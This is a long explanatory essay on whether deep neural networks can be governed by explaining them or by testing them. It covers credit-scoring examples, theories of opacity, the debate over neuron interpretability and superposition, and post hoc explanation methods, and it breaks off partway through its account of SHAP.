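# Governing deep neural networks: can they be explained well enough, or must testing take over?

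## Two ways to govern a model: understand it or test it

A deep neural network is a computer program made of many layers of simple numerical units. Developers run it on examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts its settings until its outputs come close to the right answers, so nobody writes its rules by hand. These networks recognise faces, score loan applications and, as large language models, write text and software. Anyone with access to a network can print out every number inside it, but people mostly cannot tell what the numbers mean. This is a problem for those accountable for the results, such as a bank supervisor, a police force or a lender that has rejected an applicant. In 2018 Burt, Shirrell and colleagues, in *Beyond Explainability*, a guide for lawyers and data scientists, asked how to govern a technology that "its creators can't fully explain".

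Some people want to explain deep neural networks, or expect research to make this possible, so that overseers can judge a network's design, workings and results together. Others would govern networks mainly by how they behave in tests.

### How a network works and how developers train it

Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant. It then applies a fixed function to the sum. One common function keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero, so the unit outputs max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). This output is the unit's activation for a given input. Units in the first layer work on the raw data, units in the second layer work on the activations of the first, and so on until the last layer gives the answer. The weights and constants are the network's parameters.

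Training sets the values of the parameters. Developers usually start with random numbers, run the network on examples with known answers, and measure the error with a formula called the loss. Calculus gives, for each parameter, the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss, and the training program moves every parameter a little that way: w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is a small step size. The program repeats this with many batches of examples. Nobody chooses what a given unit will respond to, and developers find out only afterwards, if at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how, in a network for images, the early layers may come to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers faces or whole objects.

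### A credit score that people can read, and one that they cannot

*How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) works through a scorecard that a lender could use to predict which credit-card applicants will fail to repay. Heavy use of existing credit counts for 5 points, a short time in employment for 3 and low age for 1, and the lender flags anyone with 6 points or more. An applicant who uses a lot of credit and has a short job history, but is not young, scores 5 + 3 = 8 and is flagged. Anyone can see what drove that result and what would have changed it. With a longer job history, the applicant would have scored 5 and passed.

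The card's general behaviour is just as easy to read off. Job history and age together add up to only 4 points, so the card never flags a person with light credit use. Heavy use alone gives 5, which is also too few, so a flagged person must meet at least one of the other conditions too. We can tell without any testing that this holds for every applicant, past or future.

Ordinary lending models use logistic regression. The lender multiplies each fact about the applicant by a coefficient, adds the results, and converts the sum z into a probability of default with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Each coefficient stands for one risk factor that an auditor can examine. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) gives this as one reason the method had become the industry's standard by the 1990s and remains so in regulated retail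 lending.

A tiny network for the same job, with invented numbers, could have two inputs: u, the share of the credit limit that the applicant uses, and m, the length of the job history, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Unit A puts out max(0, u − m), unit B puts out max(0, u + m − 1), and the risk score is 2A − 3B. Suppose credit use rises from 0.5 to 0.6. For an applicant with a short job history (m = 0.2), A goes from 0.3 to 0.4 while B stays at zero, so the risk score rises from 0.6 to 0.8. For an applicant with a long one (m = 0.8), A stays at zero while B goes from 0.3 to 0.4, so the score falls from −0.9 to −1.2. Because the effect of credit use depends on job history, no single number in the network measures how much credit use counts.

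With two units, a patient reader can still work through all the cases. A network with age as a third input and eight units in two layers of four has 41 parameters and up to 256 combinations of active and inactive units, each with its own effective coefficients. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, cites a figure of 175 billion parameters for GPT-3, a language model that is now old.

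A simple formula is not always readable. Lumadjeng and colleagues start from a loan-default model whose single equation is fully visible but multiplies forty-two features together. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite an estimate that people can follow only about seven rules. Some models are only partly readable. *findr* (2026) describes a credit-risk model that adds a neural network to a readable list of coefficients. On most of its datasets, the list came fairly close to describing the whole decision, but on two, the network accounted for a large share of the variation in the score, so a person who read only the coefficients would have missed much of what decided the loan.

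A lender would accept an opaque model mainly for its accuracy. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repays. On Taiwanese credit data, Kanziga and colleagues raised it from about 0.72 to 0.78 by adding an opaque correction to a logistic regression. The correction came from hundreds of small decision trees rather than a deep network, but it is no easier to interpret. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites a European Banking Authority finding that 54 per cent of European banks used AI in credit scoring as of November 2024, although logistic regression and related methods still dominate the estimation of default.

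### Explainability, interpretability and testing

In a Financial Stability Institute paper, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define explainability as the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human, such as why it recommended refusing a loan. They define interpretability as the extent to which a human can understand how the model works internally. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reverses these terms. In its 2023 risk management framework, *AI RMF 1.0*, explainability concerns a system's mechanisms and answers "how", while interpretability concerns the meaning of its output and answers "why". A bank that promises its supervisor an "explainable" model could therefore mean either. The Financial Stability Institute's usage is more convenient here because it matches the term "mechanistic interpretability", the research that tries to identify the computations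 inside a trained network.

Under these definitions, an interpretable model is also explainable, but the reverse does not hold. Someone might give a fair account of why a network refused a loan without understanding its internal arithmetic. Both properties come in degrees, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect that when a supervisor asks whether a model is explainable, the answer will often be "yes, to a certain extent".

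Testing means running a model on chosen inputs, or watching it in use, and judging only what it does, which doesn't require examining its parameters. A tester can feed a credit model old applications with known outcomes, alter one fact in an application to see whether the answer changes, or count defaults after the model is released. "Validation" often means the same thing, but it can be broader. NIST uses a definition from an industrial standard, which describes validation as confirmation, by objective evidence, that a product meets the requirements of a specific intended use. The definition does not specify what kind of evidence is needed.

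American bank supervisors are more definite about the evidence. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) combines three kinds: the soundness of the model's design, a comparison of its outputs with actual outcomes, and monitoring while the model is in use. Holistic governance can therefore be defined as oversight that collects all three and uses each to check the others. This is a working definition drawn from banking practice, not a legal term.

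Combining explanation with testing is useful because each can catch mistakes the other misses. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) mentions image models that took huskies for wolves when there was snow in the background. Such a model would score well on a test if the wolves in the test pictures also stood in snow. Inspecting what drives its answers could reveal the reliance on snow before release, while monitoring would reveal it later, after the model had misclassified enough huskies. The record of errors can also be used to check explanations, since a pleasing explanation that does not fit the record is probably wrong. The stakes are higher in governance. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of the field, includes among the uses of interpretable evidence checking whether a system relies on prohibited attributes, such as race in a lending decision.

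Testing provides the comparison with outcomes and the monitoring. The dispute is about whether anyone can get evidence on a deep network's design and inner workings, and how much an overseer loses without it.

### The argument for testing, premise by premise

The case for governing deep networks by tests rests on four premises, though its supporters seldom set them out separately.

1. Deep neural networks are opaque to the people who must govern them.
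2. Explanation methods will not remove that opacity in time.
3. Testing can give enough assurance without understanding.
4. Governance needs nothing that only an explanation supplies.

A model is opaque to a person who cannot follow its workings, whatever the reason, so a network may be more opaque to a regulator than to its developer. "In time" means before people rely on the network for decisions that matter, as they already do in credit and policing. What counts as "enough" depends on the use. Burt and colleagues would tolerate more unknown risk in a model that recommends films than in one that doctors use on patients.

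People often confuse two conclusions of this argument. The first, that testing must take over, needs only premises 1 and 2. If nobody can explain the network now or soon, whoever governs it has to go by its behaviour. The second, that testing is sufficient, also needs premises 3 and 4. A lender whose network nobody can explain may have only test results to go on, but it does not follow that the lender can learn enough from them, or that they give a refused applicant what the lender owes.

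The first conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that the network will be used. If a lender could use a scorecard instead, or a police force could do without the software, opacity might equally be a reason not to use the network.

Premises 1 and 2 have ample support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that the inner workings of general-purpose models "remain poorly understood". *Brokerage in the Black Box* makes the stronger claim that the opacity of large deep learning systems is structural and enduring. In 2018, Burt and colleagues hoped that the difficulty would shrink as research advanced, but they did not expect it to disappear, because they believed that the promise of these models was linked to the difficulty of fully explaining them. They recommended documentation, data checks, output analysis and continuous monitoring.

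### A recent case for validation

In *Beyond Explainability* (the same title as the 2018 guide), Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) argue that validation should be central to AI regulation. They use "validation" to mean ensuring that a system's outputs are reliable, consistent and robust. Explanations, they argue, can be wrong and still raise people's trust in a bad recommendation. Making a deep learning system explainable may also be very expensive, lower its accuracy or delay its release. Because validation examines outcomes instead of processes, they expect it to be more feasible for complex systems and to give regulators a clear benchmark. They would require validation before and after release, have independent bodies carry it out, and make developers liable for harm.

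They sort systems by two questions: is the system valid, and can people explain it?

| | Explainable | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | Valid-explainable: reliable and readable, often a simple model such as a linear regression for managing stock | Valid-opaque: reliable but inscrutable, often a deep learning system |
| **Non-valid** | Pre-valid explainable: readable but not yet proven, suited to supervised trials and not to high-stakes use | Non-valid opaque: unreliable and inscrutable, in need of audits and stress tests before release, and sometimes of a ban |

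The valid-opaque cell matters most for deep networks. A medical diagnostic tool that has passed validation belongs there, and Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel think its results can deserve trust even though nobody can explain them. They also insist that validation must not become an excuse for opacity, and that developers should have to invest in explainability wherever the cost is reasonable and the gain in fairness, accountability or human oversight is significant. They describe validation in one place as an alternative to explainability and in another as its partner, but they recommend using both and do not claim that testing is sufficient.

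Their table also assumes that people can establish a system's validity without understanding it, which is premise 3 and the point most in dispute. Somebody must already have done this before placing a system in the valid-opaque cell. The NIST framework warns that it is hard to determine whether an opaque system is accurate, secure or fair, and to keep checking as the system changes. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel offer no experiment that would settle whether premise 3 is true, and they list the limits of validation in changing systems among the questions for future research.

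### Where the rival views part company

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, accepts that black boxes are opaque and thinks that attempts to explain them are likely to perpetuate bad practice. She rejects the unstated assumption that the black box must be used, and wants developers to build models that people can understand for high-stakes decisions. If such a model does the job as well, testing does not have to replace understanding.

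Supporters of holistic governance who count on better explanations deny premise 2. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has made a hopeful forecast of this sort. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more guarded. They note that researchers are developing and improving techniques that may help financial regulators in future, but they expect large language models to remain hard to explain for some time. They therefore reject only the claim that explanations will never be good enough, which is much weaker than rejecting the claim that explanations won't be good enough in time.

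Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, object to premise 3 for general-purpose language models. When a narrow model does a single task, such as matching two photographs of a face, developers fix in advance what counts as a correct answer, so a tester can calculate error rates and break them down by ethnicity or age. A general-purpose language model writes open-ended text on any subject, and it is hard to define a correct answer for that. For example, a summary of a witness statement can leave out the one fact that mattered without containing a false sentence. Relins and Birks find no agreed standard to test such output against, and they think explanation methods are no nearer to giving assurance. They therefore recommend that police forces pause operational use of these models until adequate evidence exists.

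Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues against Premise 4 that opacity undermines a system's legitimacy regardless of its measured accuracy. People subject to a decision need to see that it rests on acceptable reasons, and a low error rate is not such a reason. NIST's framework likewise counts accurate but opaque systems as undesirable. This objection would hold even if the test were perfect. Abiri allows that "credible substitutes" for reasons might sometimes suffice, so a defender of testing could still try to show that a good enough test record is one of them.

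## What makes a deep network opaque, and whether it must stay so

A bank supervisor may be unable to follow a lender's network because the lender keeps it confidential, because the supervisor's staff don't know how to read a program, or because the arithmetic is too long for anyone to follow. The sociologist Jenna Burrell (2016) separated these cases in *How the Machine "Thinks"*. Premise 1, that deep networks are opaque to the people who must govern them, is true in all three cases, but the remedies are very different.

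### Secrecy, lack of training and scale

The lender can end the secrecy by disclosing the network, or by showing it to an auditor in confidence if it fears for its trade secrets. If the supervisor's staff lack the skill to understand the network, the supervisor can train them or hire people who already have it. Neither remedy removes Burrell's remaining kind of opacity, which comes from the way learning algorithms work at scale. She discusses a network that recognises handwritten digits. A person explaining how to spot an 8 would mention two closed loops, but the network does not break the task into steps of that sort, so even someone with the full program and a doctorate in computer science would not find the loops in it.

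These kinds of opacity are easy to confuse in practice, and the confusion sometimes benefits companies. For example, a company may say that nobody can explain its network when the real obstacle is that it does not want to hand over the training data.

*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel 2020) distinguishes three levels of transparency: knowing the algorithm, which is the general rule for turning inputs into outputs; knowing the code that carries out the algorithm; and knowing what the machine did on a particular run, with its actual hardware and data. An auditor can know one of these without the others. A printed scorecard, for example, shows the algorithm but not whether a faulty file gave one applicant the wrong age.

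Deep networks are an unusual case on this scheme because their code is often short and readable, and an engineer can record every activation in a run, yet people don't know the algorithm. The code contains instructions to multiply, add and replace negative sums with zero, and these could be the same for a network that scores loans and one that sorts huskies from wolves. The two networks would differ in their parameters. A regulator who demands only a network's source code will therefore learn very little about its decisions.

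### Which property of a network is to blame

Anders Søgaard (2024) looks for the source of opacity at the level of the algorithm and defines two kinds. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how its parameters came from its training data. A doctor might justify a diagnosis by pointing to a patch on the scan that looks like a tumour, which corresponds to explaining an inference, or by recalling past patients with the same symptoms, which corresponds to explaining the effect of training.

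Writers have attributed the opacity of deep networks to five of their common properties. Søgaard tests each property by adding it to a model that everyone can read, such as a small decision tree, and asking whether the model becomes opaque.

| Property | Meaning | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | The network has a very large number of parameters | Yes | No |
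| Continuity | It passes on values from a continuous scale, not discrete symbols | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | An input's effect is not a fixed multiple of its value | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Its inner parameters have no defined meaning of their own | No | No |
| Incrementality | It learns from small batches of data in a random order | No | Yes |

Nonlinearity fails the test because people cope with it all the time. A simple income tax takes nothing below a threshold and a fixed share above it, which is the same shape as the function max(0, x) in a network's units. A decision tree with a million nested conditions, on the other hand, would defeat any reader, although each condition is plain. Incrementality works differently. Even a network with two parameters is training-opaque, because thousands of examples have nudged each parameter and the result can depend on their order. (Some procedures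 reach the same model whatever the order, and Søgaard exempts these.)

He has found no small model in the literature that is inference-opaque, though he does not claim to have proved that size is the only possible source of inference-opacity. One objection is that the properties may cause opacity in combination, and the networks in the previous section give this some support. A reader can work through a linear formula with 41 coefficients one at a time, though it is tedious. The eight-unit network also has 41 parameters, but the reader must know which of its up to 256 combinations of units applies as well. Nonlinearity may not make a model opaque by itself, but it seems to lower the size at which opacity begins.

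Søgaard thinks that explanation methods can reduce inference-opacity. A smaller model can describe one that is too big to grasp, but the smaller it is, the more it leaves out, just as a half-page summary of a long novel leaves out more than a full page does. The model also has to shrink a lot. Engineers can sometimes remove 19 out of 20 parameters with little loss of performance, but that still leaves 50,000 in a network of a million. He is less hopeful about training-opacity, where a full account would have to cover every update to every parameter.

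If he is right, deep networks are not opaque in any special way, and the hundreds of small decision trees that Kanziga and colleagues added to a credit model are opaque for the same reason. It then matters whether a network has parts that people can describe briefly, because a summary has to be built from such parts.

### Why single units are hard to read

The obvious parts of a network to study are its units, usually called neurons. One could show the network many inputs, note which ones strongly activate a given unit, and write down what they have in common, but this often failed. In the best-known case, a unit in InceptionV1, an image network from 2014, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic, meaning it seems to have several unrelated meanings.

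The leading explanation has been the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has units. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains that with one concept per unit, a network of 1,000 units could hold at most 1,000 concepts, and even recognising dogs takes many smaller concepts. A network can represent more concepts by using combinations of units.

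Suppose that a layer has only two units, x and y, whose activations may be negative, and that the network has to keep track of three concepts. It could give each concept its own direction, with equal angles between them:

| Concept present | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Car | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| Tree | −1 | 0 |

The next layer can recover the concepts by computing a score for each one. The cat score is max(0, 0.5x + 0.87y), the car score is max(0, 0.5x − 0.87y), and the tree score is max(0, −x). For a picture of a cat, the cat score is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The car score would be 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, which the function replaces with zero, and the tree score is also zero. So the network can tell the three apart. But someone who studies x alone will find that it is 0.5 for both cats and cars, and will see no sense in it.

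Packing concepts together this way makes them interfere with each other. If a cat and a car appear together, the activations add up to x = 1 and y = 0, and both scores drop to 0.5. If all three concepts appear, the activations add up to zero, and so every score is zero. Superposition is therefore useful only when the concepts seldom occur together. With thousands of units instead of two, there is room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles, so they interfere much less.

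On this hypothesis, an auditor cannot label the units, because each holds a more or less arbitrary mix of concepts. The auditor must first separate the concepts, usually with a second model called a sparse autoencoder. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) provides some evidence for this. It reports that sparse autoencoders, applied to InceptionV1's early layers, revealed curve detectors that were not apparent in any individual unit and that filled gaps in the known set. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic units into parts that each mixed fewer concepts.

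### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

Nick Cammarata, who worked on the early studies of InceptionV1 at OpenAI and is now at the interpretability research company Goodfire, helped to make the case for superposition. He withdrew that case on 15 October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that he and others had misread the classic examples and that a network's own units are the legible parts people were looking for.

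He begins with the cat-and-car unit. Earlier researchers had relied on synthetic pictures, which a program adjusts step by step until they activate a unit as strongly as possible. According to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a report on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, the training photographs contained so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in these pictures whether or not the unit responded to them. Cammarata's team constrained the program to stay closer to the way real photographs activate the unit, and also looked at what suppresses it. They found that sharp V shapes activated the unit, including flames, the pointed faces of foxes and the jets of water from a fireboat, while balls, wheels and round faces suppressed it.

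With some ingenuity, one can find a similarity between almost any two things, so a shape shared by cats and cars would be weak evidence on its own. The foxes and fireboats are better evidence because they are neither cats nor cars, yet the V shape also accounts for them.

The other classic example was a group of connected units in which a signal for cars seemed to spread into units for dogs. In 2020 Cammarata and his co-authors interpreted this as the network storing one concept among unrelated ones, to be read out later. He now reports that no later unit reads out that combination. According to 雷峰网, the supposed dog units respond to symmetrical things facing the camera, and photographs often show both dogs and cars that way.

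Cammarata also tried to force superposition to appear. He cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 units to 10 and trained the network again. If networks that run short of units pack unrelated things together, each of these ten should have responded to a mix of unrelated things. Instead, they responded to broader groups of related shapes. One unit, for example, responded to curves and loops at all angles. This is a fairly direct test of the hypothesis, though only in one layer of one image network.

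He attributes most of the remaining confusion to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a unit's range branches out during training. One unit in a language model first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A person who saw only the end result would call the unit polysemantic. He also blames old designs. The last layer of InceptionV1 had almost no readable units, but when he used modern design features with the same training data and model size, 99 to 100 per cent of the units in that layer were easy to interpret.

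### How the audit decided what was legible

Cammarata and his colleagues did a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A unit in such a model can have a strongly positive or a strongly negative activation, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately. The team estimated that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of units interpretable in an older model by its most generous measure. The models, tools and criteria have all changed since then, so the difference does not measure progress.

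AI agents did much of the work of finding out what units do. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) describes how an agent studies the inputs that activate a unit, proposes a function for it, checks the units before and after it, and designs new experiments, including a search for counterexamples. In a blind test, one agent describes the unit, and a second agent, which cannot see the unit's parameters or activations, has to use that description to write new text that will activate it.

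On 200 randomly chosen units, 76 per cent of the new texts activated the unit strongly, counting only the descriptions that could be assessed. Agents also wrote near misses, texts on a similar subject that should not activate the unit, and 11 per cent of those did. The near misses matter because a vague description such as "words about travel" would pass the first half of the test too easily. The descriptions carry real information about the units, but about a quarter of the predictions failed. The test does not confirm the 90 per cent figure, because that figure estimates how many poles have a single job, while the test measures how well the descriptions predict activation.

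That estimate depends on choices that Cammarata describes. One unit responds strongly to the *Titanic*, and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether it has one job or several depends on how weak an activation must be before the auditor ignores it. The auditor also has to decide whether the same idiom in two languages is one thing or two. Cammarata's tools also overcounted jobs. They looked only at the preceding text, so they listed unrelated jobs for the *Titanic* unit where it was in fact predicting the word "boat". He advises treating the percentage as a rough indication.

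On 10 November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, published firmer measurements of a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. This model is a mixture of experts, meaning it sends each token (a word or part of a word) through only a few of its many sub-networks. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in those sub-networks to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. The model's predictions therefore depend mostly on a small set of strongly activated units, which are also the ones people can describe best.

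They then tested the descriptions. Given a unit's description, a second model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether the unit would respond to a passage, though the passages used for comparison were random text, which is easier to rule out than text that almost fits the description. In another test, they switched a unit off, which made the language model worse, and then replaced the unit's activations with a model's guesses based on the description. For strong activations, this reversed 73 per cent of the recoverable damage. Tigges and colleagues accept that some units are genuinely polysemantic.

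Research from outside Goodfire points the same way. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a unit adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One unit in a Llama model responded to questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics seem unrelated, but in both cases the unit makes the answer "John" more likely. They found that a unit contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

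### The replies

Many researchers welcomed the essay, but others thought it promised too much. *MIT Technology Review* collected some of their objections, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall situation significantly. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) adds that he thinks the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

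Potts called the claim about single units a "hunch" before the November paper appeared, and the word is now too harsh. His other complaint still holds. Cammarata himself has conceded that some readers took his claims too far and that nobody knows how much combinations of units matter.

Size is part of the difficulty, as Søgaard would expect. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the Goodfire experiment on 23 open models, measuring how many units each must keep per token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the largest has so many more units that it still needed about twenty times as many. Even the sparse model in the Goodfire paper kept 320 units per layer in its chosen sub-networks. Across forty layers, for example, that would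 be 12,800 units for a single token, and a reader with a perfect description of each would still have to put the descriptions together.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that both sides of the older argument may be partly right. She expects something like superposition in a language model's residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, where the need to save space is greatest. She doesn't expect it in the units that the Goodfire researchers studied, because packing concepts together everywhere would cause too much interference.

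Secrecy also contributes to opacity. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the Goodfire research but points out that outsiders cannot know whether its techniques apply to commercial models whose designs are unpublished. The audits examined models that anyone can download.

### How 90 per cent and 0.01 per cent can both be true

Cammarata's figure is a share of unit poles, while Hilton's concerns the inner workings as a whole. Two neighbouring layers of 1,000 units each, with every unit in the first feeding every unit in the second, have 2,000 units and a million connecting weights. If agents have written good descriptions of 1,800 units, and researchers have worked out what 90 of the weights contribute to the network's answers, then 90 per cent of the units are legible but people understand only 0.009 per cent of the connections. Hilton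 may have counted differently, but any count that includes how the parts work together will give a far lower figure than a count of labelled parts.

The two-unit credit network from the previous section shows why this matters to an auditor. Unit A outputs max(0, u − m), so its label could be "uses more of the credit limit than the length of the job history would suggest". Unit B outputs max(0, u + m − 1), so its label could be "heavy use and a long job history combined". Every unit is legible. But the risk score is 2A − 3B, and if the lender changed it to −2A + 3B, the change would reverse many of the decisions and leave both labels correct. An auditor with only the labels could not tell which of the two networks was in use.

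Shone and Dunlap found that making a real model get a fact wrong generally takes changes to many units, though most of these represent concepts related to that fact. This helps anyone who wants to trace how a model recalls a fact. It is less helpful to a supervisor who wants to be sure that a network never uses an applicant's ethnicity, because that guarantee has to cover every route through the network, including routes through the few per cent of units that nobody has understood.

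### What people can learn without reading the units

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll objects to the idea of an inscrutable system. He argues that others can examine the purpose people built the software for, the choices and assumptions they made, and the results. When a system is a closed box, he thinks, it is often because someone with power over it prefers it that way.

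A reviewer of a lender's network can ask what the lender wanted to predict, where the old loan records came from, which applicants are missing from them and who approved the network's release. If the lender used to turn away nearly everyone from one district, its records contain few borrowers from there, so the reviewer has good reason to doubt the network's scores for that district even before examining individual units.

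But such a review covers what the developers meant and did, and training can produce something they neither intended nor noticed. A network trained on photographs of wolves in snow may come to rely on the snow. A reviewer who went through the photographs might spot this, but only if they thought to look for it. Training-opacity limits the review because even with a complete record of the data, nobody can tell which parameters training produced from it. A general-purpose language model's purpose is also so broad that it rules out very little.

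Kroll is right that no network is wholly inscrutable, but premise 1 is still fair as a narrower claim. At the end of 2026, nobody can give a general account of why a large deep network produces its outputs, not even its developers or a regulator with full access. The regulator is usually worse off than the developers because of secrecy and lack of staff, which a government can do something about.

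The premise should not go as far as *Brokerage in the Black Box*, which treats opacity as part of the nature of deep networks. The strongest technical reason for that view was that single units seemed to make no sense, but many units in the models examined so far have turned out to make sense. The remaining obstacle is the size of these networks and the number of ways their parts combine. It is serious, but better methods could reduce it, so premise 1 cannot establish premise 2.

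## Explanations of single outputs, and whether they are faithful

A separate method can explain one of a network's outputs without anyone reading the network's units. For a loan decision, the method can run the network on altered versions of the application and report which facts made the most difference. Researchers call this a post hoc explanation because it comes after the output. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which found that the explanation techniques UK financial firms used most were feature importance scores and a method called SHAP. If such explanations were good enough for governance, premise 2 (that explanation methods will not remove opacity in time) would already be false.

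### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what caused the output, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns against confusing the two. It gives the example of a program trained on human-written explanations to write similar ones for a model's decisions. Such a program learns to write explanations that sound good, but nothing ensures that they describe what caused the decision. A lender could use one to tell every refused applicant that the reason was debt, even if the network had based its decision on the postcode.

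Rudin argues that any post hoc explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model everywhere, the lender could discard the model and use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the reader cannot tell which ones. This objection is strong against any simple stand-in for a whole model, but weaker against an explanation of a single loan refusal, which can leave out nearly everything about the network and still be right about that refusal.

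A simple model built to explain a complex one can also match its outputs while relying on different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear approximation of COMPAS that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so the approximation could have used race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS didn't use it.

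### LIME and saliency maps

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It explains why a model put a text in a certain category as follows:

1. Make thousands of copies of the text, each with a random selection of words removed.
2. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
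4. Fit a linear formula to the recorded outputs, using only a few words.
5. Report those words and their coefficients as the explanation.

LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where f is the original model and Ω is a penalty for complexity. L adds up the squared differences between f and g over all the copies, and π gives closer copies more weight. The user has to decide how quickly the weights fall off with distance, and the explanation can depend on that choice.

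Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a model that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94 per cent accuracy on posts not used in training. The explanation listed words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. The accuracy test had not revealed the model's reliance on headers, presumably because the test posts had similar ones. So an imperfect explanation can still expose a fault, though finding out how often requires experiments with planted faults.

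LIME's inventors acknowledge that if the model's behaviour is highly non-linear even near the case in question, there may be no faithful linear formula. But LIME can measure how well its formula fits and report that to the user.

For images, the most common explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that matter most to the output. The simplest uses the gradient ∂S/∂x, the rate at which the score S for a category changes when a pixel x changes slightly. Integrated Gradients adds up these gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies each pixel's total by the difference in that pixel between the two images. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. GradCAM uses a late layer of the network, so its maps are coarser. Guided Backpropagation drops negative values as it works backwards through the network, which produces sharp, attractive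 pictures.

Even an accurate saliency map shows only where the relevant pixels are. Rudin prints two maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the category "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost identical.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "with £1,000 less debt, you would have got the loan". *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) gives a way to compute one. For an applicant x and a desired output y′, a program searches for an altered applicant x′ that minimises

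λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is small when the altered applicant gets nearly the desired output, and the second is small when the alteration is slight. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. To measure the distance d, it divides the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies, then adds up the results. The division is needed because a year of age should not count the same as a pound of income. This distance tends to favour changes to only a few features.

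Anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual by submitting the altered application, so its narrow claim is as faithful as an explanation can be, but it leaves a lot out. On the scorecard in the first section, which flags anyone with 6 points or more, a young applicant with heavy credit use and a short job history has 9. Lighter credit use would lower the score to 4, and no other single change would be enough. The explanation would therefore mention only credit use, although age also counts toward the score. For the same reason, the 2017 paper warns that a counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant.

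On images, the same search often finds a change that people can barely see but that makes the network put the picture in a different category. A description of that change is true but useless as an explanation.

### SHAP

SHAP divides up the difference between a model's output for one person and its average output among the features of that person's case. Suppose that a loan model predicts a 10 per cent risk of default when it has no information about an applicant, 30 per cent given the applicant's debt, 20 per cent given the late payments, and 50 per cent given both. The two facts together raise the risk by 40 points. How much of this is due to the debt depends on which fact comes first:

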